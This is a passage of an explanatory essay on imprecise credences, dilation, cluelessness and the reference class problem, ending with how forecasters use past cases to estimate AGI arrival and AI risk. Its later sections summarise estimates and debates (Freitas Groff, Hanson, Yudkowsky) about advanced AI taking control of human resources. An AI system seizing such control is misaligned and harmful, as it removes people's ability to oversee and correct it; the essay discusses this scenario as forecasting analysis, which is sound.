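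She could avoid this by always acting on the midpoint of her range, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to her. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range, because evidence too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45% is also too thin to justify a price of exactly $45.

Another proposal is that refusing A narrows her range to 60–80%, so she then accepts B. But by the same reasoning, someone who chose to wear a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain, even though that choice is no evidence about the weather.

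She might instead plan to accept B whenever she refuses A. Elga replies that once she has refused A, B has the same possible payoffs as if she had never been offered A. She cares only about money, so he sees no reason why she may refuse B if she was never offered A but not if she has refused A.

Elga later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, that his argument does not apply to one rule, under which a person judges each option by its lowest expected gain and takes into account what she will do next. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because B alone could have an expected gain of −$7.50, and she will end up with nothing. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because the two together guarantee $5, while A alone could have an expected gain of −$5. She therefore accepts A and then B. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also disputes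 Elga's claim that only single probabilities can prevent her from refusing both.

Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. They defend rules that permit an agent to refuse both of Elga's bets. Levi had also accepted that an agent may refuse both, because he saw no obligation to base two separate choices on the same probability.

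Refusing both bets does seem foolish when she knows that both are coming, but this is a fault in how she chooses, and she can avoid it by looking ahead. It doesn't show that her evidence about rain supports a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if Elga's argument worked, it would also prove that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong a conclusion.

Elga's conclusion would also be of limited help to someone who needs to choose a number. He explicitly allows that the same evidence may permit several credences, as long as each person's credence is precise. One person could answer 18% to the toothpaste question and another 91%, and his argument wouldn't show that either was wrong.

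### Learning that widens a range

A drawback of the rule that escapes Elga's argument is that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, because learning something can widen their range of probabilities. Philosophers call this widening *dilation*, and the best-known example comes from Roger White.

Suppose a friend knows whether a certain beetle has wings, but you know so little about it that your probability that it does is a range from 10% to 90%. She takes a fair coin, writes the true answer ("wings" or "no wings") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and paints over the original markings. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "wings" facing up. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

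Before you saw the coin, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now you know that it landed heads if the beetle has wings and tails if it doesn't. Your credence in heads must therefore match your credence in wings, so it widens to a range of 10% to 90%. It would have widened to the same range if "no wings" had come up, so you could have predicted this before looking.

White considers this a sign that something is wrong with ranges, because if you know what your credence will be after you look, you should have it already. But each member of the set has reasoned correctly. A member who was 90% confident of wings becomes 90% confident of heads on seeing "wings", and one who was 20% confident of wings becomes 20% confident of heads. The side facing up is irrelevant only to someone whose credence in wings is exactly 50%. The two results also leave you in different states, since the member who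 was 90% confident of wings would become only 10% confident of heads on seeing "no wings".

Even if dilation involves no error in reasoning, it affects decisions. Suppose you can pay $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Without looking at the coin, you expect to gain $5. If you look, your lowest probability for heads is 10%, so your lowest expected gain is $10 minus $45, or −$35, and under the cautious rule you don't buy. Someone who follows that rule would pay up to $5 not to look before deciding. By contrast, the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximizes expected value with a single probability function never expects to do worse by getting free information.

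### Learning that changes nothing

A range of 0 to 1 seems a natural way to represent complete ignorance, but it creates a different problem, called *inertia*. Suppose a box contains either 80% white balls or 20% white balls, and you draw some balls, putting each one back. If p is your credence that the box is mostly white, drawing one white ball changes it to

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

Applying this to every member of the set gives the following ranges:

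| Range before drawing | After one white ball | After five white balls in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.31 to 0.97 | 0.991 to 0.9999 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.04 to 0.997 | 0.91 to 0.99999 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The first two ranges shrink toward 1, as they should. The last one stays the same, however many white balls you draw. Members who start at 0 or 1 can never move, but the range wouldn't shrink even if you removed them. After five white balls, a member who started at 1/1,025 has reached 1/2, but others started so low that they are still close to 0. The same is true after any number of white balls.

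Walley accepted this result. He considered the range from 0 to 1 a trivial model of complete ignorance and pointed out that people with slightly narrower ranges can learn. Someone who starts with a range of 0.01 to 0.99, for example, can learn from the box. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further than Walley and argues that 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. Another option is to remove members who gave a very low probability to what then happened. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise credences.

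### Where should a range begin and end?

Inertia makes it harder to say which functions belong in the set. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder describes the common answer of including every function compatible with the evidence. This works well for Ellsberg's urn, where the contents limit the probability of black to between 0 and 2/3. But if "compatible" means only that the evidence doesn't rule a function out, someone who knows almost nothing about a box must include nearly every function, so she will never learn what is in it.

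She therefore has to exclude some extreme functions, and the evidence may not settle which ones. Her choice affects the result. In the table, after one white ball, a starting range of 0.1 to 0.9 puts the chance that the box is mostly white at 31% or more, while a starting range of 0.01 to 0.99 puts it only at 4% or more. Elga's range of 10% to 80% is arbitrary too, since he chose it only for convenience.

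A person who finds a credence of exactly 45% too precise should also wonder why her range begins at exactly 10%. She could make the ends vague, or use a set of sets, but then she would have to specify those. If she assigns a probability to each member of the set, she can use those probabilities to average the members into a single number, as Obama could have done with his advisers' estimates. But if she acts on that average, she can't make the choices people usually make in Ellsberg's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a practical answer to this regress, which is that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires.

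It is often easier to defend a claim that a probability is at least 10% than a claim that it is exactly 27%, even though fixing the two ends of a range seems harder than fixing one number. The ends may not need to be exact, either. If a person will carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 5%, it doesn't matter whether her range is 10% to 80% or 15% to 70%. But if her threshold is 12%, the lower end matters, and choosing it is as hard as choosing a single number.

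Ranges are also harder to check against events. Someone who always answers "0 to 1" is never wrong but tells us nothing, so a good scoring method must reward precision as well as accuracy. Proper scoring rules do this for single credences by making an honest report the best strategy. The statistician Teddy Seidenfeld and his colleagues proved that, for imprecise probabilities, no rule that gives a single numerical score can make an honest report strictly better than every other report.

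### Cluelessness and unawareness

Wide ranges cause the most trouble for people who try to count every effect of an act, including those in the distant future. The philosopher Hilary Greaves's paper *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about such effects. An example of the first is helping someone across a road, which may delay a few drivers, change which children people later conceive and so alter the rest of history. But you have no more reason to expect these changes to be bad than good, so Greaves thinks you can ignore them.

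She worries more about acts that have specific arguments on both sides. Saving children from malaria, for instance, may affect the size of a population, which could have good or bad consequences for a long time. These arguments don't cancel out merely because they point in opposite directions. Suppose a donation directly saves ten lives, and its long-run effects could be anything from 1,000 lives lost to 1,000 lives saved. The total is between 990 lives lost and 1,010 saved. A donor who expected the long-run effects to be zero would expect to save ten lives overall, but one who expected them to be 11 lives lost would expect to do harm.

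In *Maximal Cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen considers what follows if a person must prefer one act to another only when every function in her set gives it a higher expected value. He argues that someone who cares equally about everyone, now and in the future, may then have no obligation to support the Against Malaria Foundation rather than the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. This doesn't mean that the two charities do equal good, since adding a little to one donation wouldn't settle the choice, just as the extra dollar didn't settle the choice about the toothpaste ticket.

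In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni made a related argument from *unawareness*, people's inability to list all the possible consequences of what they do. One of his examples is whether to pause AI development. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a reply published on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the considerations on each side. A pause gives safety research and governments time to catch up, but reckless developers may ignore it, and responsible ones may build up work and release it all at once when the pause ends. DiGiovanni concludes that an impartial altruist has no justified reason to prefer either option. He accepts that people can make justified decisions about local goals in familiar areas without knowing every possible outcome, so his argument is about acts judged by all their consequences.

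*From Cluelessness to Clarity* describes Mogensen's test as requiring an option to do better in every scenario, and objects that this is too strict. Such a test would rule out almost everything, since even an excellent vaccine does worse than no vaccine in the rare case where it harms someone. But an argument based on imprecise probabilities can use a weaker test, and Mogensen's does. It requires an option to have a higher expected value on every probability function in the set, which a very good vaccine could easily have.

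One option can pass even when the two options' ranges overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that a set contains two probability functions. The first gives a risk of catastrophe of 2% with a pause and 5% without one, and the second gives 30% with a pause and 40% without one. The ranges, 2% to 30% with a pause and 5% to 40% without one, overlap heavily, but the risk is lower with a pause under both functions. To show that someone is clueless about which option is safer, one has to find reasonable functions that rank the options differently. Unimagined outcomes create such a disagreement only if they might reverse the ranking.

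*From Cluelessness to Clarity* proposes comparing the worst outcome of each option instead. In its example, a patient who takes medicine faces a longer hospital stay at worst, while one who doesn't may die. For AI, the worst case is a misaligned system in use whether or not there is a pause, so the options tie. The reply then recommends practical ways to make each worst case less bad, such as testing and staged releases if development continues, or safety tools and agreements if it pauses.

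This advice is useful, but the proposed test is less decisive than the medical example suggests. Medicine can also kill a patient, for instance through an allergic reaction, so comparing the worst cases would end in a tie there too unless the comparison accounted for how likely each death is. Few people would be indifferent between a 1% and a 50% chance of the same disaster, even though the worst cases are equally bad.

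Grilo (2026) rejects the unawareness argument because it relies on imprecise probabilities, citing Elga's paper *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* in a post of the same title. If every credence must be a single number, one option always has a higher expected value than the other, or the two are equal. But Elga has conceded that at least one rule for choosing with ranges of probabilities escapes his objection, so his paper doesn't rule ranges out. Requiring a single number also wouldn't remove the donor's difficulty, because she would still have to decide whether to count the long-run effects of her gift as zero or as 11 lives lost, and her evidence might not favor either figure.

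## What is the reference class problem, and whom does it trouble?

People who estimate a probability, as a single number or a range, usually start from how often the outcome occurred in similar cases. Those cases are the *reference class*, and the outcome's frequency among them is its *base rate*. The reference class problem is that any event, such as the death of von Mises's Mr X, belongs to many reference classes, which may give it different probabilities.

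### John Smith's chances

In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the logician John Venn began with the easy task of inferring from a group to an individual. If eight in ten men aged 50 live another eleven years, we can infer something about whether John Smith, aged 50, will reach 61. Venn then supposed that we start with the individual and have to work at "finding out the appropriate series", in a passage that *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reprints.

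This is difficult because John, a man of 50, is also English and consumptive (he has tuberculosis). Apart from Venn's eight in ten, the figures below are invented.

| Class | Share who reach 61 | Expected payout on a £1,000 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Men of 50 | 80% | £200 |
| Englishmen of 50 | 85% | £150 |
| Consumptive men of 50 | 40% | £600 |

The policy pays if John dies before he is 61. All three percentages can be correct because each describes a different group that John belongs to. Von Mises would say that John himself has no probability of reaching 61, but the insurer still has to decide what to charge him.

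### The narrowest class with reliable records

A common answer is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. If the insurer has good records for both men and Englishmen, it should use the records for Englishmen. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) traces this rule to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who published it in 1949.

The rule often works. The historian John Hope Franklin recalled that a white woman at his club in Washington handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so she may have been relying on a real frequency. But all the attendants wore uniforms. She should have used the narrower class of black men at the club who were not in uniform, none of whom were attendants.

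Narrowing a class also leaves fewer cases to count. If the insurer considered only people exactly like John, it would have no past cases. With 1,000 records of consumptive men, a frequency of 40% is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 10 points with 25 records. Reichenbach's rule does not specify how many records are enough.

The rule fails when two classes are equally narrow and disagree. Suppose the insurer has good records for Englishmen and for consumptive men, but almost none for consumptive Englishmen. Neither class contains the other, so the rule gives no way to choose between 85% and 40%. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, so the two classes support opposite conclusions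 about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

We can usually infer little about people who belong to two classes from the frequencies in each class. Suppose 8,500 of 10,000 Englishmen reached the age of 61, as did 400 of 1,000 consumptive men, and 50 men were in both groups. All 50 could have reached 61, or none of them, without changing either total.

Occasionally the totals do give the answer. Roth and Tolbert discuss a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom paid. Ten of the spectators were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether he is classed as a spectator, a Scout or a Canadian. But nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so one of them must have been a Canadian Scout. Alfred therefore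 certainly paid. If 20 people had paid, the totals would no longer settle the question.

The insurer could instead assume that consumption reduces an Englishman's odds of reaching 61 by the same factor as it reduces men's odds in general. Men's odds are 4 to 1 and consumptive men's are 2 to 3, which is a sixth as high. Dividing an Englishman's odds by six gives John about a 49% chance of reaching 61. This estimate would be wrong if English doctors treated consumption unusually well or badly, and the insurer could find that out only from records of consumptive Englishmen, which it doesn't have.

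Salmon proposed a stricter standard, under which a suitable class is one that nobody can divide further in a way that changes the frequency. Roth and Tolbert object that no one can find such a class with finite data, or even confirm having found one, because that would require checking every possible division.

### Does the problem trouble only frequentists?

Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as an objection to the frequency interpretation of probability. In 2007 Hájek argued that versions of the other interpretations face it too, and that the versions that escape it do so only by giving no useful guidance.

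If a probability is a share of equally possible cases, someone must decide which cases to count. That is why the probability for the factory's cube depended on whether we described it by side length, face area or volume. On the logical interpretation, John's probability of reaching 61 depends on the evidence, so it changes when we learn that he is ill. Even if we use all our evidence, we still need to know how strongly "consumptive Englishman of 50" supports "will reach 61". In Carnap's miniature worlds, different measures of support gave different answers.

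Physical tendencies depend on how we describe the situation. On a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, an ordinary spin has a 1 in 37 tendency to land on any given number. But *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) recounts that in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the outcomes better than that and used it successfully in casinos. The same spin is both an ordinary spin and a spin with a ball moving at a particular speed, and these descriptions give it different tendencies. If the real tendency depends on the complete state of the world at that moment, nobody could ever find out what it is.

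Radical subjectivists, who require only that a person's probabilities be coherent, can escape the problem. On their view, John may be 40%, 85% or 99% confident of reaching 61, and he doesn't have to change his mind to match any frequency, so he doesn't need a reference class. Hájek calls accounts that escape in such ways "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why probabilities should guide what anyone does.

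Most subjectivists want more than coherence, so they add a rule that ties credences to something outside the person, and the problem returns. If the rule is to match known frequencies, John still has to choose which one. A rule to match physical tendencies raises the roulette question. He could instead defer to experts, but experts disagree. Suppose his doctor gives him a 35% chance of reaching 61 and an actuary gives him 60%. As with the estimates from Obama's advisers, the combined figure depends on how much weight he gives each one.

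John might choose the weights by checking how accurate each expert has been. But the doctor may have been accurate about patients in general and poor at predicting how long consumptives live, while the actuary may have a good record with Englishmen and none with invalids. So John has to decide which of their past predictions are similar enough to this one.

A subjectivist can fairly reply that none of this makes her contradict herself. She can consider the frequencies and expert opinions together and settle on one credence, but someone else could settle on a very different one and be just as coherent. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a credence doesn't solve the problem. We still need to know which objective considerations should constrain credences.

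### Two problems

Hájek separates a *metaphysical* problem, about what John's probability of reaching 61 really is, from an *epistemological* one, about which probability John should use.

Hájek thinks the metaphysical problem disappears if all probabilities are conditional. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define conditional ones from them, as P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Hájek instead treats conditional probability as basic. John then has a probability of 0.8 given that he is a man of 50, 0.85 given that he is an Englishman of 50, and 0.4 given that he is a consumptive man of 50. These probabilities don't conflict, because each depends on a different condition and John has no further probability "in itself".

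Höltgen doubts that naming a class is enough to fix even a conditional probability, because different mortality tables can give different figures for the same description. A hospital's table of consumptive Englishmen, for example, may include sicker men than an insurer's. John therefore has to choose a set of records as well as a class, and this doesn't restore the idea of one true probability for him.

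Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains. John may have to decide whether to buy an annuity, which pays him a yearly income for life. It looks like a good purchase if he has an 85% chance of reaching 61 and probably a bad one if he has a 40% chance. He can't act on three conditional probabilities at once, and if he is told to use everything he knows, he must again rely on the class of consumptive Englishmen, for whom there are hardly any records.

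A government faces the same difficulty if it accepts that the probability of catastrophe in an AI race depends on which class of past events the race is placed in. It can agree with Hájek's account of probability and still not know which figure to act on.

### What more data can settle

This problem matters in court. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) gives examples of questions that lawyers answer with statistics, such as how much a damaged property was worth or how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. If no principle favors one class over another, each side can choose the comparison that helps it. A homeowner might compare her house with renovated houses on her street, while the insurer compares it with every house in town.

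Cheng's solution, in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), is to borrow methods of *model selection* from statistics. A choice of classes becomes a statistical model, and the best model balances how well it fits past cases against how complicated it is. The main measure he discusses is the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of frequencies the model estimates, and L is the probability it gives to the observed results. A lower score is better. Suppose we have records of 100 men aged 50, of whom 80 lived to 61. Forty were English, and 34 of those survived. Ten had consumption, and four of those survived.

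| Model | Frequencies estimated | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| One survival rate for everyone | 1 | 102.1 |
| Separate rates for Englishmen and others | 2 | 103.0 |
| Separate rates for consumptives and others | 2 | 95.3 |

Separating the Englishmen improves the fit too little to justify giving them their own rate, but separating the consumptives improves it a lot. The best of these three models groups John with the consumptives and gives him a 40% chance. In his comment on Cheng's article, Franklin turned to related methods called *feature selection*, which look for characteristics that help predict an outcome.

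These methods make the choice of class less arbitrary, though they don't remove all judgment. AIC adds 2 to the score for each extra rate. Another common criterion, BIC, adds about 4.6 when there are 100 records, so a division that improves the fit by 3 points passes under AIC but fails under BIC. More importantly, both criteria require records of many outcomes, and John must resemble the men in the records. For a one-off event, an analyst would first have to decide which past events to include in the data, which is already a choice of reference class.

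Modern machine learning can use thousands of characteristics at once, but Roth and Tolbert argue that it still does not find the right reference class by itself, because equally accurate neural networks often make different predictions about the same people. They also argue, however, that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions together.

Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will need to return within 12 weeks. The models seem equally accurate overall, but the first gives 1,000 patients a 30% chance of returning and the second gives the same patients a 10% chance. The hospital can treat these patients as a new reference class. Their return rate can't be both 30% and 10%, so at least one model must be wrong about the group by ten points or more. If 240 of them (24%) return, the hospital then lowers the first model's predictions for such patients by six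 points and raises the second's by 14, which makes both more accurate.

The hospital can repeat this wherever the models still disagree about a large enough group. Each correction reduces a model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end. Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 records could be enough to make two fairly good models agree to within five percentage points on 95% of patients. The number doesn't depend on how many characteristics the models use.

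But Roth and Tolbert say that this leaves the problem unsolved for an individual. The two models may still disagree about a particular patient, and even where they agree, both may lack information relevant to her case. The method also needs new cases that come from the same population as the old ones. It can't settle a disagreement between advisers about an AI race, because there is no group of races in which to count the outcomes.

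### Is there a problem at all?

Höltgen thinks the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". In his view, every probability comes from a *prediction method*, which selects some features of a situation and turns them into a number. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on statistics about women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen says she could treat this as her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on the doctors' method. Other doctors could choose different features and reach a different figure, and neither figure would be a property of Jolie herself.

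The right method then depends on what people want it for. Höltgen calls a set of predictions *calibrated* if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen, which is broader than the usual meaning. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 men aged 50 a policy that pays £1,000 if they die before 61, and gives each man a 20% chance of dying by then. If 200 die, it pays out the £200,000 it expected. It doesn't need to know which men will die, so it can ignore their illnesses. But if the price attracts mostly men with tuberculosis, many more than 200 will die, and the insurer needs a method that is calibrated for the people who buy its policies.

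This is a good answer for the insurer because it has many customers and pays the same amount for each death. Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated among events with equal stakes, choosing the decision policy with the highest expected value gives the highest total value. He also admits that calibration isn't the only thing that matters. A forecaster who gives every man an 80% chance of reaching 61 may be calibrated but less useful than one who can tell the healthy from the sick.

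A method's past record is some evidence of how it will perform. Suppose its predictions are too high by an average of 20 percentage points across a large population. The average error would be smaller than five points in at most about one in ten samples of 200 predictions, and one in 250 samples of 500, according to Höltgen's formula. This supports trusting a method that has done well, as long as the new cases resemble the ones in the sample.

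Höltgen's argument is weakest for one-off decisions, as he largely recognizes. He says that someone who makes only a few high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, can't reasonably expect her predictions to be calibrated on such a small set. A single prediction of 12% is never calibrated, since the event either happens or doesn't. He thinks a good past record still gives some reason to trust a prediction about one event, and that more caution may be sensible when the stakes are high.

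Pooling a prediction about an AI race with predictions about elections and trade wouldn't help much, because a forecaster can be calibrated across all of them and still make an error about the race that could matter far more than the rest put together. Höltgen equates Knightian uncertainty with having no trusted prediction method. On his account, then, the problem is deciding which method to trust rather than which class the event belongs to, and that may be just as hard for an event with no close precedent.

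### When is the problem mild, and when is it severe?

The problem's importance depends partly on whether the frequencies differ enough to change the decision. If the insurer charges John £250 for his £1,000 policy, it expects a profit whether his chance of reaching 61 is 80% or 85%, so it needn't choose between men and Englishmen. At 40% it expects a loss of £350, so it must decide whether to take his illness into account. Small differences can also matter if the stakes are high enough. A government might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe but refuse a 3% chance.

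Sometimes the same option is best in every reference class, even though the frequencies differ. If a treatment improves survival among Englishmen and among consumptives, John, a consumptive Englishman, has some reason to take it without deciding which group to use as his reference class. He can't be certain it will help him, because a treatment that helps both groups on average could still harm the few people who belong to both.

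Independent evidence for ranking the classes also matters. Doctors know how tuberculosis damages the lungs, and they know of no comparable way for being English to affect how long John lives. This gives them a reason, independent of the frequencies themselves, to prefer the class of consumptives. Past predictions can provide such a reason too. If illness has predicted survival better than nationality in many other countries, it will probably do so in England.

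A one-off event can have a mild reference class problem. Nobody has built a particular new bridge before, but engineers know that its materials and span affect its safety and that its color doesn't, so they can choose suitable comparisons. The problem is severe when plausible classes give very different frequencies and people also disagree about what causes the outcome. Someone who expects advanced AI to behave like earlier technologies will choose a different class from someone who expects it to behave like a rival species. Each can cite a base rate, but only people who already accept the comparison will find it persuasive.

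## Do past cases yield usable probabilities for advanced AI, a pause or a race?

People have compared advanced AI with many things besides earlier technologies and rival species. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used so many reference classes, dozens or even hundreds, that he summarized them by their lowest, highest and average values. *AGI catastrophe and takeover* presents results from the same work. It estimates the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, will take control of the resources humans now control. The estimates range from 5% to 60%, depending on the reference class, and average about 16% to 26%. But the average depends on which reference classes he included and on the weights he chose, partly by intuition.

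### What people compare advanced AI with

The economist Robin Hanson compares advanced AI with economic revolutions. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he lists four times when growth became much faster: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. By his figures, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and farming societies doubled every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. If the next transition is similar, he expects the economy to take between a week and a month to double.

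Hanson also observed that pioneers gained a smaller advantage with each transition. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expects the next transition to produce only moderate inequality, and doesn't expect an AI built in a basement to take over the world. A reader objected that rivals could easily copy farming and industry, whereas a company can keep an AI system's code on its own servers.

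The comparison with rival species is more alarming. Envisioning's *Gorilla Problem* credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with popularizing the idea that people may become as powerless beside advanced AI as gorillas are beside people. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that a smarter and better organized newcomer usually changes its surroundings to suit itself. To get numbers, Freitas Groff asked what share of species died out because a more capable one appeared, and what share of their resources the newcomer took. But people design AI and can test it before releasing it, which gorillas couldn't do with humans, and people disagree about how much that difference matters.

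Others compare AI with dangerous inventions. AI Impacts, a research group, describes an argument that AI would help people invent harmful technologies faster and give more people access to them. The group mentions that the physicist Leo Szilard realized in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, that nuclear chain reactions might be possible. However, the history of nuclear weapons can support either side, because people built them quickly but have not used one in war since 1945.

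Even a class with plenty of data may not include anything as bad as the outcome in question. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which show that deadlier attacks are rarer in a regular pattern. Extending the pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. He advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the pattern holds over a thousandfold range of deaths and the calculation extends it by a factor of ten million. If the line on his graph curved down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower. A similar calculation from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably also give a very low risk, but that figure would apply to today's systems.

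A skeptic can instead use the record of failed predictions. A blogger called taw classed the belief that AI will transform the world with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, he said, had ever come true. Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study of past AI predictions gives examples such as Alan Turing's 1950 forecast that a machine would pass his test of conversation by 2000. Hanson made a similar comparison in a conversation that AI Impacts summarized, saying that the AI boom of the time looked no different from earlier ones and that AI was probably at least a century away. Later progress counts against that comparison. In September 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI said that one of its models had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. A missed date is also weak evidence that something will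 never happen, since many inventions arrived later than their enthusiasts expected.

These classes answer different questions. Hanson's revolutions are about growth, the species are about who controls resources, and the failed predictions are about whether advanced AI will arrive at all. Someone could consistently believe that AI will arrive late, double the economy every month and then displace people. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any reference class exists for the risk of extinction from AI. If they mean a class that most people in the debate would accept, nothing on Freitas Groff's list refutes them.

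### The dispute over the outside view

Hanson called his method the *outside view*, a term from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's 1993 work. Someone who takes the outside view looks at how similar cases turned out, whereas an inside view relies on the details of the case itself, such as a project's plan and the obstacles to it.

Experiments support the outside view for some tasks. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline, which would have been a better forecast than the one based on their plans. Hanson thought people who wrote about the future of AI were making the same mistake, because they imagined the details and forgot how quickly errors build up.

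The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded the next day with an imaginary dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. One speaker doubts that comparisons work between processes with very different causes, such as waking from sleep and returning from death. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) then set out when he would use each method. If people understand every part of a problem precisely, as with the path of a moon rocket, they can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before. If the problem resembles many earlier ones, as the students' essays did, past results are the better guide. If the underlying causes have changed, he thinks neither method works well, and people can only think through the causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side.

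Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Human engineers produced that trend. He expected progress to speed up if minds that ran a million times faster did the engineering instead, but he would not say by how much.

Hanson took the "outside view" but still gave a 25% to 50% chance that his series of growth periods would not continue as before. He and Yudkowsky differed more on whether a single AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

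In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called the exchange of rival comparisons "reference class tennis". If he had to choose, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that people who expect things to continue much as before will look foolish. He pointed out that each outcome would seem to confirm a different comparison afterward: the origin of life if one AI takes over, farming if the whole economy speeds up, and a failed prophecy if nothing happens. A student's next essay resembles the past ones about as much as they resemble each other, but this isn't true of AI compared with farming and industry.

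Hanson replied in the comments that inside and outside views differ only in degree. Outside views use familiar categories and short chains of inference, while inside views use more specialized ideas and longer chains. He asked how well Yudkowsky's ideas, such as "self-improving", had worked when other people used them to make predictions. That is a fair request, because causal arguments need a track record too. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later examined the smaller predictions the two made along the way and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. These predictions were mostly about side issues, so they do little to settle who is right about a takeover.

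By 2021, people were using the phrase "outside view" for much more than its original meaning. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021), an AI forecaster who had once recommended the method, lists uses he had heard, including extending a trend, deferring to a survey and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and he worried that the good results of real reference classes were lending credibility to plain intuition. He also rejected the claim that people must use the outside view on AI because nobody has seen a takeoff (a rapid rise in AI's abilities), arguing that a reference class works best when people have seen many cases.

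Kokotajlo did not object to reference classes, but suggested that people name the method they are using. One reviewer objected that "outside view" and "inside view" mark a useful difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. Both can be right. An adviser who says that catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" should be able to say which past cases she has counted. If she has counted none, the phrase gives no extra support to her opinion.

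### Davidson's forecast of AGI

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, counted past cases in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He asked what someone should believe about the arrival of AGI if she had been in isolation since 1956, when AI research began, and knew only how much effort had gone into the research and that it hadn't yet produced AGI.

In Davidson's simplest model, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. By the formula used earlier for Keynes's box of balls, after 64 years without success, the chance of success is 1/66 in the next year and 20% by the end of 2036. But the formula also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Treating each month as a trial raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Davidson concluded that the formula leaves out the common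 knowledge that ambitious research rarely succeeds right away.

He therefore replaced the 50% with a lower first-year chance, f. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/f + n). Multiplying together the chances of failure over m years, and subtracting the result from 1, gives the chance of success within m years:

m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

With f = 1/300, 64 failed years up to 2020 and 16 more years to the end of 2036, the probability is 16/379, or 4.2%. Davidson used four reference classes to choose f.

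| Reference class | First-year chance | How informative Davidson thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that an established research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 | Most |
| Inventions that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Major technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
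| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The best data were about mathematical conjectures, the class he considered least relevant. For the most relevant class he had 11 examples, with a median time to completion of 75 years. All 11 were successes, so he had to guess how many comparable efforts had failed. He called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range for f of 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. When he also counted trials by the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, his central estimate rose to about 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%.

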